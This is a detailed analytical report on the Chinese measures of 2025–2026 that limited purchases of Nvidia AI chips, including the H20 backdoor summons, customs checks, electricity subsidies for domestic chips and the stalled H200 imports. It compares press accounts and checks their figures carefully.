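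Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a trade-policy database, uses the word "reportedly" in its description of the order but lists the measure as "in force" from 5 November. Reuters published its story that day, but the instructions had gone out over the preceding weeks. The entry relies on the Reuters story and its two sources, so it does not independently confirm the order.

### How much of the market the order could reach

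The phrase "any state funds" could make the order very broad. Reuters reported that most Chinese data centres had received some state help with construction. It reviewed government tenders and found more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data-centre projects since 2021, but it could not determine how many projects the order covered.

The $100 billion figure is hard to reconcile with Reuters' own July investigation, which also used government procurement documents. That investigation found state investment in computing centres of just over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in 2025 up to that point, or about $5.5 billion in total. If both reviews had measured the same thing, the other $94 billion or so would have to come from 2021, 2022 and a few months of 2025, which is implausible. The November figure probably counts something broader, perhaps the full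 value of every project with some state backing, which would include private money. Part of the total also went on land, buildings and power supply, so it overstates the chip purchases that Beijing could redirect to Huawei.

The order could still reach private companies through small subsidies, such as Shanghai's construction support. A private operator that accepted public money for one part of a project might be unable to use Nvidia chips in the rest, though it could turn the subsidy down. It is unknown whether cheap land, tax relief or vouchers for renting computing power also count as state funds.

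The number of centres covered is also a poor guide to how much AI work was affected. A speaker at an industry event said the MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by June 2025, but four sources in the July investigation estimated that centres were using only about 20% to 30% of their capacity. If the new state-funded centres are similarly underused, replacing their Nvidia cards would affect chip sales more than it would affect where Chinese companies train and run their models.

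### The procurement list

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a third measure, aimed at public buyers. Two people told Zijing Wu (2025) that the MIIT had recently added AI processors from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Cambricon, to its list of approved suppliers. The list is part of *Xinchuang*, a long-running campaign to replace foreign computers and software in the public sector. The list guides government agencies, public institutions and state-owned companies, and it had already helped push out Intel and AMD processors and Microsoft's Windows.

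The ministry had not published the new list and did not respond to the newspaper's questions, but several agencies and state companies had already received it. The sources said this was the first time public-sector groups had received written instructions to support domestic AI chips. If so, the November order probably either reached data centres orally or went to project developers whom these sources did not have in mind.

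An executive at a state-owned financial institution said it had set aside 100 million yuan ($14 million) in 2025 for domestic AI chips from the list, but that most of the Chinese processors it had bought were sitting idle. Its trading models ran on Nvidia hardware, and moving them to Huawei's chips would have meant rewriting code in a language the staff did not know. Sellers would still report these idle chips as sales, and surveys would count them in the domestic share. The institution had apparently spent much of a year's budget on chips that had joined the list only "recently", so either the list had circulated earlier or the institution had started buying before the chips were on it.

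TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* notes that the listing came before Donald Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The listing was therefore not a reaction to that announcement, though officials may have expected Washington to loosen its rules.

The Financial Times reported that the list included Cambricon and Huawei, but Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* wrote that it "only includes" them. Agarwal, in *China turns to domestic AI chips*, was more careful, writing that China had included "some domestic" AI chips. Tom's Hardware's mistake led it, five months later, to describe a list of seven suppliers as a large expansion from the two of December, in *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* (2026). Nobody outside the government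 and the list's recipients knows how many suppliers the December list had.

Officials acted openly in May 2026, when two state evaluation centres, one for information security and one for state secrets, certified nine Chinese AI chips for three years. Two each came from Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Cambricon, which had been on the December list, was missing. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit their chips, so Cambricon's absence does not mean that it failed.

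These certificates come from a separate scheme, which first published results for general-purpose processors, operating systems and databases in December 2023, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*. A place on the scheme's list can help a supplier qualify for tenders, mainly in Xinchuang purchasing. The certificates don't confirm the contents of the MIIT's list, but they make the Financial Times' account more believable, since Chinese authorities were evidently extending their procurement system to AI chips. A certificate doesn't require anyone to buy the chip, and private cloud companies are outside the system unless they sell to the state.

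### The draft plan for 2 trillion yuan

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and the aim was to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg cited an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter".

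Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, were to provide at least 80% of "technology such as AI chips". The 80% could be a share of the chips alone or of all the equipment. For example, if AI accelerators made up half of a data centre's equipment budget and Chinese companies supplied everything else, foreign companies could supply two-fifths of the accelerators by value if the 80% applied to all the equipment, but only one-fifth if it applied to accelerators alone.

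The sources told Bloomberg that the plan was still in early discussions and that details could change. The 2 trillion yuan did not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it was unclear how their data centres would work with the state network. Even if adopted as reported, the plan would not necessarily dictate what those companies buy.

In *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, disputed that the sum was new. Officials had projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when the NDRC, the MIIT and the National Data Administration launched guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025. The two figures may not cover the same spending, because the earlier one was the total investment that officials expected the programme to drive, while Bloomberg's excluded spending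 by private companies. Trivium did not trace the 80% share to the 2025 guidelines or offer evidence against it.

Some outlets kept Bloomberg's caveats. The Daily Star's *China prepares $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, a Reuters summary, repeated that discussions were at an early stage. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) also called the plan a draft, but an 80% minimum doesn't justify the headline's "shut out". Bloomberg itself, however, had written of "effectively squeezing out" Nvidia. A week later, a version of the headline for *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) also said domestic chips would power "all" of the network. Within a month, by 8 July, Fortune (2026) was treating the proposal as a budget, reporting that China "is allocating" the money, although the government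 had made no announcement in the meantime.

Officials have spoken about the network several times since Bloomberg's report. On 18 June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building it, with the government coordinating and guiding, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). This is in tension with a plan built on state operators and government bonds, but Li did not deny the report, and a project that officials call market-led can still restrict its suppliers. On 31 July, another NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, drew attention to tens of thousands of domestic AI chips running at a national computing hub in Zhengzhou, as 大象新闻's *数万张国产AI芯片在郑州高速运行！国家发改委今天专门提到它* (2026) reported. Jiang was promoting the chips' capabilities and did not announce a quota.

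The computing network is one of the "Six Networks", a programme that also covers water, power, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) described the programme as the first to bring China's biggest infrastructure projects together. In September, Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reported that a top-level decision in April had made the computing network part of the programme. Xinhua said China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026, up 177% in a year, but did not say how much of it ran on domestic chips.

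Neither of two later national plans appears to set a quota for domestic chips. On 23 October the Communist Party's commission for cybersecurity issued a plan for digital development up to 2030. Its passage on the computing network, summarised in National Business Daily's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026), calls for coordinating computing with electricity and telecoms and for research into computing in space, but sets no domestic share. On 26 November the MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC issued a roadmap for the communications network. It promotes the "large-scale adoption" of high-end chips and key software, according to *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* (Ma, 2026), which mentions no percentage. By early December 2026 the government had neither published a final version of the plan Bloomberg described nor publicly denied that it existed.

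The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the November 2025 order. If every new state-funded data centre already had to use only domestic AI chips, a national plan that allowed state-run centres 20% foreign technology would be less strict. The 20% might be meant for equipment other than AI chips. The November order might have applied only in some provinces, or officials might have eased it because Chinese chipmakers could not supply enough. Neither text is public, so there is no way to tell which explanation is correct, and it would be a mistake to treat both reports as describing rules in force at the same time.

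## Reported pressure on private firms in 2025

The 50% rule, the November 2025 order and the procurement list concerned public bodies and data centres that take public money. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent mostly buy chips with their own money. Between July and December 2025, the press reported a separate series of instructions to companies like these, several from the CAC, the internet regulator. Only one step in the series is on the public record, and the CAC addressed it to Nvidia rather than to its customers.

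News reports often called these steps a "ban", but some were milder. A ban forbids a company to buy or use a chip. When officials ask a company to justify an order, it can still buy the chips if they accept its reasons. When they only discourage purchases, it can buy without approval, but officials may hold this against it when it next applies for a permit.

| Date in 2025 | Authority | Recipient | Instruction | Evidence |
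| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 July | CAC | Nvidia | Explain alleged security risks in the H20 | Public notice |
| Reported 12 August | Unnamed authorities | A range of state and private firms | Avoid the H20, or justify orders for it | Anonymous sources |
| Reported 17 September | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | Stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel orders | Anonymous sources |
| Reported 10 October | Customs, with the CAC | Chip importers | Submit to stricter checks at ports | Anonymous sources |
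| Reported 26 November | Unnamed regulators | ByteDance | Use no Nvidia chips in new data centres | Two anonymous employees |

### The summons over the H20

About two weeks after Washington promised to allow H20 sales again, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a way to enter or control a device without its owner's knowledge. The regulator announced the meeting on its website (Associated Press in Fortune, 2025), and the state news agency Xinhua repeated the announcement in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

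A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the notice. Companies could be fined at most 500,000 yuan ($70,000) for the violations at issue. A formal cybersecurity review, which the CAC had not opened, was a greater risk to Nvidia. After Micron failed one in 2023, even companies outside critical infrastructure became wary of its products. The H20 summons did not require Chinese companies to stop buying, but Micron's case gave them a reason to wait.

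The CAC based its case largely on American proposals. Its notice cited US lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. In *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), CGTN, the state broadcaster's English-language service, linked the summons to a bill by Senator Tom Cotton and remarks by Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips.

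Cotton's bill, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. As introduced on 8 May 2025, it did not require a shut-off function, but it told the department to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work and to later require any additional mechanism it considered appropriate. Foster planned to go further with rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He called the tracking technology readily available, but the article described a start-up block as technically harder. If Foster was one of the CAC's experts, the regulator had wrongly applied his remarks about tracking to remote shutdown.

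The proposals became milder over time. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, listed on-site audits and company certificates as alternatives to electronic tracking. A later text bars interpreting the bill as requiring a "kill switch", according to the Center for AI Safety, an American group that supports the bill. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026, when Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

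### How tracking or a shut-off could work

Foster's supporters favour tracking chips by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, so it could not be mistaken for a local one.

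Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the tracking method would identify the country a chip is in, while the Center for AI Safety says it would be accurate to about 50 miles and could be added with a software update alone. Either level of precision would help American officials find smuggled chips. The tracking would be a backdoor only if the chip's owner did not know about it.

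On 10 August 2025 Yuyuantiantan, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips*, which described several ways to build a backdoor into Nvidia's H20 chip. According to the article, the chip's power-management circuit could cut the power or make the voltage unstable after a set running time, such as 500 hours. The program that starts the chip could check its location or licence and stop the chip from starting if the check failed. An update to Nvidia's CUDA software could also carry a command that activates a hidden function.

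Operators could block most remote commands and location signals by inspecting updates before installing them and keeping the chips' servers off the open internet. Those precautions would not stop a timer inside the chip, and an extra circuit is extremely hard to find among tens of billions of transistors.

### What China and Nvidia have published

The CAC's notice alleged serious security problems but described none. Yuyuantiantan explained what an American company could build into a chip but did not identify a backdoor in any H20. Its best evidence came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which had reported that many of the functions needed to control chips after sale already existed in products from Nvidia and other companies. These functions have ordinary security uses, and their presence doesn't show that Nvidia had combined them into a hidden tracker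 or switch.

One of the article's examples, a 500-hour timer, would have been easy to notice. Chinese companies had been running H20s since 2024, so a timer in those chips would have gone off long before, after about three weeks of continuous use. The companies' experience cannot rule out a remote switch that nobody has used yet, or a change to newer chips.

Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, CTV News reported. On 5 August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Like the CAC, the company considered a built-in switch dangerous, arguing that it would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It compared the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. The statement included no test results,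 design documents or findings from an outside inspection of the H20 that Chinese buyers could use to check Nvidia's denial.

Later events supported the CAC's claim about tracking, but not its suggestion that the H20 had a backdoor. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that lets data-centre operators verify where their chips are, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). The company planned to introduce it on its newer Blackwell chips. Chinascope reported that Nvidia said it could not use the software to control customers' systems and that data flowed only from the chips to its servers. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could carry out the bill's tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's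 Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

Nvidia's software was optional at first. Faisal reported that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track processors for US government audits. That gives Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad a more concrete reason to worry about American monitoring than the CAC offered in 2025. However, the requirement is public and does not involve a shut-off.

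### Advice against the H20

Bloomberg reported on 12 August 2025 that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms in the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20 (*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). The authorities objected most strongly to state enterprises or private companies using it for government or national security work. The word "notices" suggests written instructions, but nobody has published one, and Bloomberg's sources did not name the agencies that sent them.

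According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg had spoken to more than half a dozen people, and the Financial Times reported the same day that Beijing was demanding that technology companies justify their H20 orders. The two accounts are compatible, since an official can discourage a purchase by asking why the company needs it. Reuters wrote in *China urges firms not to use Nvidia's H20 chips, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately confirm Bloomberg's account.

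Neither report described a general ban. A private company running its own chatbot could apparently still order H20s in August if it was willing to explain why. Capital Brief's *China tells companies not to use Nvidia H20 chips in fresh guidance* quoted Nvidia's reply that the H20 was neither a military product nor meant for government infrastructure. Nvidia was in effect giving up the customers under the strictest guidance to keep its commercial ones.

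The emphasis on government and security work suggests that officials took the backdoor risk seriously, or at least wanted companies to think so. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the American think tank RAND, saw a commercial purpose. In a longer version of Bloomberg's article published by Advisor Perspectives (2025), he argued that Beijing was using uncertainty to guarantee buyers for everything Huawei could make, while letting companies meet the rest of their needs with H20s. Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models. If that estimate was roughly right, Beijing had good reason not to ban the chip.

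Pride may also have been a factor. Two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly dismissed the H20 as an old "fourth-generation" chip and said selling it could slow Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs reported that scepticism about the chip rose sharply in China afterwards. The notices could have gone out for all of these reasons.

### The order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D

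In September the CAC reportedly went further against a different chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Wu, Leng and Bradshaw (2025) reported on 17 September that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that week to end their testing and orders of the chip. Their Financial Times article, *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*, cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Several companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers.

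Later that day, Bloomberg confirmed the order through its own anonymous sources in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). This order can be called a ban because the sources described neither an exception nor a way to apply for one. For the companies concerned, it is also the best-supported unpublished instruction to private firms, since two newsrooms reported the same regulator, chip and week.

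It is less certain whether the CAC banned other Nvidia chips. The Financial Times first reported that companies had to stop buying "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Early copies of the story, including Reuters' *China tells tech firms to stop buying all of Nvidia’s AI chips*, kept the word. In October the Financial Times again described the September instruction as covering "all Nvidia products", without mentioning its earlier correction. It may have learned more by then, but Bloomberg's sources named only the RTX Pro 6000D.

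This order is the clearest case in 2025 of Beijing, rather than Washington, preventing a purchase. Nvidia could sell the chip in China without an American licence, and its customers were already testing it when the CAC intervened. Even so, the order may have prevented few sales. Demand for the chip had been "lukewarm", according to a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today, *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025), and a company that says it would order thousands of chips may change its mind after testing them.

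The order also came during trade negotiations. On 15 September, China's market regulator had announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke antitrust law when it bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020. American and Chinese officials were meeting in Madrid at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). The finding didn't restrict any buyer, but if Beijing was putting pressure on Nvidia to gain an advantage in the talks, it could have meant the chip order to be temporary too.

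### Checks at the ports

By October, customs officers were checking whether local companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D chips. Three people told the Financial Times for *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* that teams had gone to major ports in the previous few weeks to inspect chip shipments, starting with those two models. The officers were coordinating with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Customs did not respond to the Financial Times or to Reuters, whose story ran in The Standard as *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*.

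The border checks made the advice against the H20 harder to ignore. In August, a company could buy H20s if it was willing to displease the regulator. By October, it also risked having its shipment held at the border. The sources did not describe a formal import ban or say how many shipments officers had stopped.

One of the three people said that the inspections had since expanded to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. Chinese customs had previously let chips through as long as importers paid the duties, although selling many of them to China broke American law. The Financial Times estimated that smugglers had brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips in the three months from May. Officers were now also checking past shipments for false declarations, two of the people said, and an investigation of the American trading firm Tower Research was part of the campaign.

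Whatever its motive, China was therefore helping to enforce US export controls, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two governments' actions. If fewer smuggled Nvidia chips reached Chinese data centres after October 2025, Chinese customs might be more responsible than American investigators.

### ByteDance's new data centres

On 26 November 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Chinese regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. It cited two ByteDance employees, according to *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*, a Reuters story published by The Standard. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, partly because it feared that Washington would cut off supplies.

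As described, this instruction was a ban, like the RTX Pro 6000D order, but it restricted the use of chips rather than their purchase. ByteDance could not have installed H20s in a new building even if it had bought them legally before April 2025. It could apparently keep running H20s in its existing data centres, and perhaps add more there. The instruction would therefore have reduced the value of a stockpile as well as future orders.

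If the CAC had ended all Nvidia purchases in September, a separate ban on using the chips in new data centres would have been needed mainly to cover chips that firms had already stockpiled. The separate ban makes more sense if the September order covered only the RTX Pro 6000D. The report also relies on two sources from a single company, so it is weak evidence about other firms. Regulators may have given Alibaba and Tencent the same instruction, or they may have singled out ByteDance because it had bought the most.

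The Standard, citing Bloomberg, later reported that regulators had asked firms in August to "halt new orders" of Nvidia's AI chips. That wording was stronger and broader than Bloomberg's report of 12 August, which described notices discouraging use of one chip, the H20.

### Cheaper electricity for domestic chips

Companies that switched to domestic chips also received help with running costs. On 4 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres. According to Trivium China (2025), they did so after several technology companies complained to regulators that most chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers were less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. The complaints suggest these companies were using domestic chips they would not have chosen on cost alone.

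According to the newspaper's text as quoted by Wccftech, the discounts applied in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centres, but excluded sites with foreign chips. investingLive (2025) also mentioned cash payments. The newspaper again relied on anonymous sources, although local governments have less reason to hide a discount than an order.

Suppose a data centre with H20s uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year at 0.4 yuan each, for a bill of 40 million yuan. If domestic chips use 40% more electricity for the same output, the bill rises to 56 million. A discount of about 29% would bring it back to 40 million. With the full 50% discount, the operator would pay 28 million, 30% less than with H20s.

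Later articles disagree about what the Financial Times's figure of 30–50% measured. TechChannel News's *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* reported that domestic chips use 30–50% more power than the H20, while the Taiwanese site cnyes reported that their energy efficiency is 30–50% lower. A chip with half the efficiency needs twice the electricity for the same work, so cnyes's version is considerably worse for the domestic chips.

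| Domestic chips compared with the H20 | Electricity for the same output (H20 = 100) | Discount at which bills are equal | Bill after 50% discount (H20 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% more power | 130 | 23% | 65 |
| 40% more power | 140 | 29% | 70 |
| 50% more power | 150 | 33% | 75 |
| 30% lower efficiency | 143 | 30% | 71 |
| 40% lower efficiency | 167 | 40% | 83 |
| 50% lower efficiency | 200 | 50% | 100 |

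In the worst case, half-price electricity only offsets the domestic chips' extra consumption. The discount was "up to" half, so some data centres received a smaller one.

In the 40% example, an operator that does all its work on domestic chips pays 28 million yuan. If it moves a tenth of the work to Nvidia H20s and loses the discount on the whole site, it pays about 54 million. The discount therefore encourages companies to keep Nvidia chips out of subsidised data centres and put them elsewhere, even if some of the work in those centres runs badly on domestic chips.

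Electricity is still a small part of a chip's cost. An H20 running at its full 400 watts all year uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which cost 1,400 yuan ($200) at the same price. The rest of the server and the cooling might double that. A 30% saving would be worth perhaps $60 to $120 a year on a card that sold for more than $10,000. This is enough to address a complaint about running costs, but not to persuade a company to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips.

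The discounts also seem inconsistent with Beijing's criticism of the H20 as wasteful. Yuyuantiantan cited calculations by unnamed institutions that the chip performs about 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below the 0.5 it gave as the "energy-saving" standard for server chips of this kind. The 0.37 figure matches the H20's speed on 16-bit numbers divided by its maximum power. But the standard counts only arithmetic and ignores the H20's efficient memory, so a chip could meet it and still use more electricity than the H20 to answer the same user questions.

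## Chinese import approvals for Nvidia's H200 in 2026

Beijing's order against the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025 may have cost Nvidia little, because few buyers were keen on that chip. Demand for the H200 was much stronger. By December 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each, according to *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a January 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard. Washington opened the way to sales in January 2026, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. This is the clearest case of the Chinese government blocking a chip that Chinese companies wanted and American rules allowed.

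### From refusal to small allowances

The US Commerce Department released its new licensing rule on 13 January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The same day, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told customs agents, who clear goods for importers, that the chip could not enter China. Reuters had three sources for each instruction, and one of them called it "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons, and Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered existing orders or only new ones. The Information reported that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

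Two weeks later Beijing appeared to relent. While Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to four people cited in The Standard's Reuters report, *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. Officials were still working out the conditions attached to the approvals. They had earlier discussed making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 order, but the sources did not say whether this was one of the conditions. A fifth source said the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet converting the approvals into purchase orders. Many of the December orders for two million chips were therefore probably not firm commitments.

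Nvidia had hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (LexisNexis). On 24 February, David Peters, an American export enforcement official, told Congress that the company had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

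American licensing may have caused part of this early delay, but that explanation became much weaker in May. By then the Commerce Department had cleared ten companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia still had not made a delivery. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said that month that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country". This is stronger evidence of a Chinese obstacle than most press reports, because she said it publicly and investors relied on it.

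On 8 July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI start-up DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, cited a separate source who confirmed the plan. Both articles described an easing, which it was compared with the previous months, but the reported total was less than half of what Beijing had conditionally approved in January.

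On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s to mainland China and Hong Kong, a quantity he called "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

In August, two people told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters summary, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland. Regulators told them they could ship it to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had just told customers they could order H200 products again, subject to NDRC approval, according to now財經's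 *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Hong Kong was a poor substitute for the mainland because it was short of data centres and its power supply was in doubt. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting to go to the mainland, according to two people cited by Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Running them all at their full 700 watts each would take 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

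One of Reuters' sources said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Three people said small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

The stockpile figure should be treated with caution. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of these chips reached Hong Kong within the next four months. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. If they had all taken the prescribed route through the United States, they would have incurred about $4 billion in tariffs at that price, with no assurance that China would let them in. Reuters did not report who owned them. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia itself held about 500,000 H200s, mostly reserved for Chinese customers, so the company may have moved much of that stock to Hong Kong in the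 hope of an approval.

On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Hopper generation includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter.

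At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. This is only a rough guide to how many reached the mainland, because Hopper also includes the H20 and Nvidia may have counted chips delivered to Hong Kong as sales to China. Even so, $2.4 billion is small compared with every other figure for the H200.

| Quantity | H200s | Value at $27,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese companies' orders by December 2025 | Over 2 million | Over $54 billion |
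| US allowance, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 | 1 million | $27 billion |
| Chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | $16 billion |
| China's conditional approvals, January 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over $11 billion |
| Possible total of China's approvals, July 2026 | Under 200,000 | Under $5.4 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China, late July to late October 2026 | About 89,000, if all were H200s | $2.4 billion |

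American limits would have prevented Chinese companies from buying all two million chips, but they do not explain why 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, since that number fits within the US allowance even after adding the quarter's sales. A separate US condition, which caps exports to China at half of a product's American sales, could have lowered the allowance, but Nvidia would have had little reason to send chips to Hong Kong that it could not legally deliver.

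The H200's absence after 17 November is much weaker evidence of Beijing's position. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's sales to China were under heightened scrutiny in the United States, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026). Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg article. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the announcement.

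Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interpreted the halt as Nvidia's own choice to stop testing Washington's patience, but noted that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Both may have mattered. Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales to China, but this is weak evidence, because Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the previous quarter and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products. The best period for judging Beijing's restrictions is therefore from May, when American approvals were in place, to mid-November.

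### What buyers were willing to pay

At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, one person told Reuters. This was about three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s at $27,000 each would cost $216,000, or $270,000 if the buyer also paid the American tariff. The rest of the server cannot plausibly account for the remaining $600,000 or more of the asking price.

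These are asking prices from a single source, and nobody has shown that a buyer paid them. On 21 October, a university procurement result listed two H200 cards at a lower but firmer price of 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is still more than twice Nvidia's reported price. The H200 also comes as a plug-in card for ordinary servers, so the university may have bought a different version from the one in the eight-card machines.

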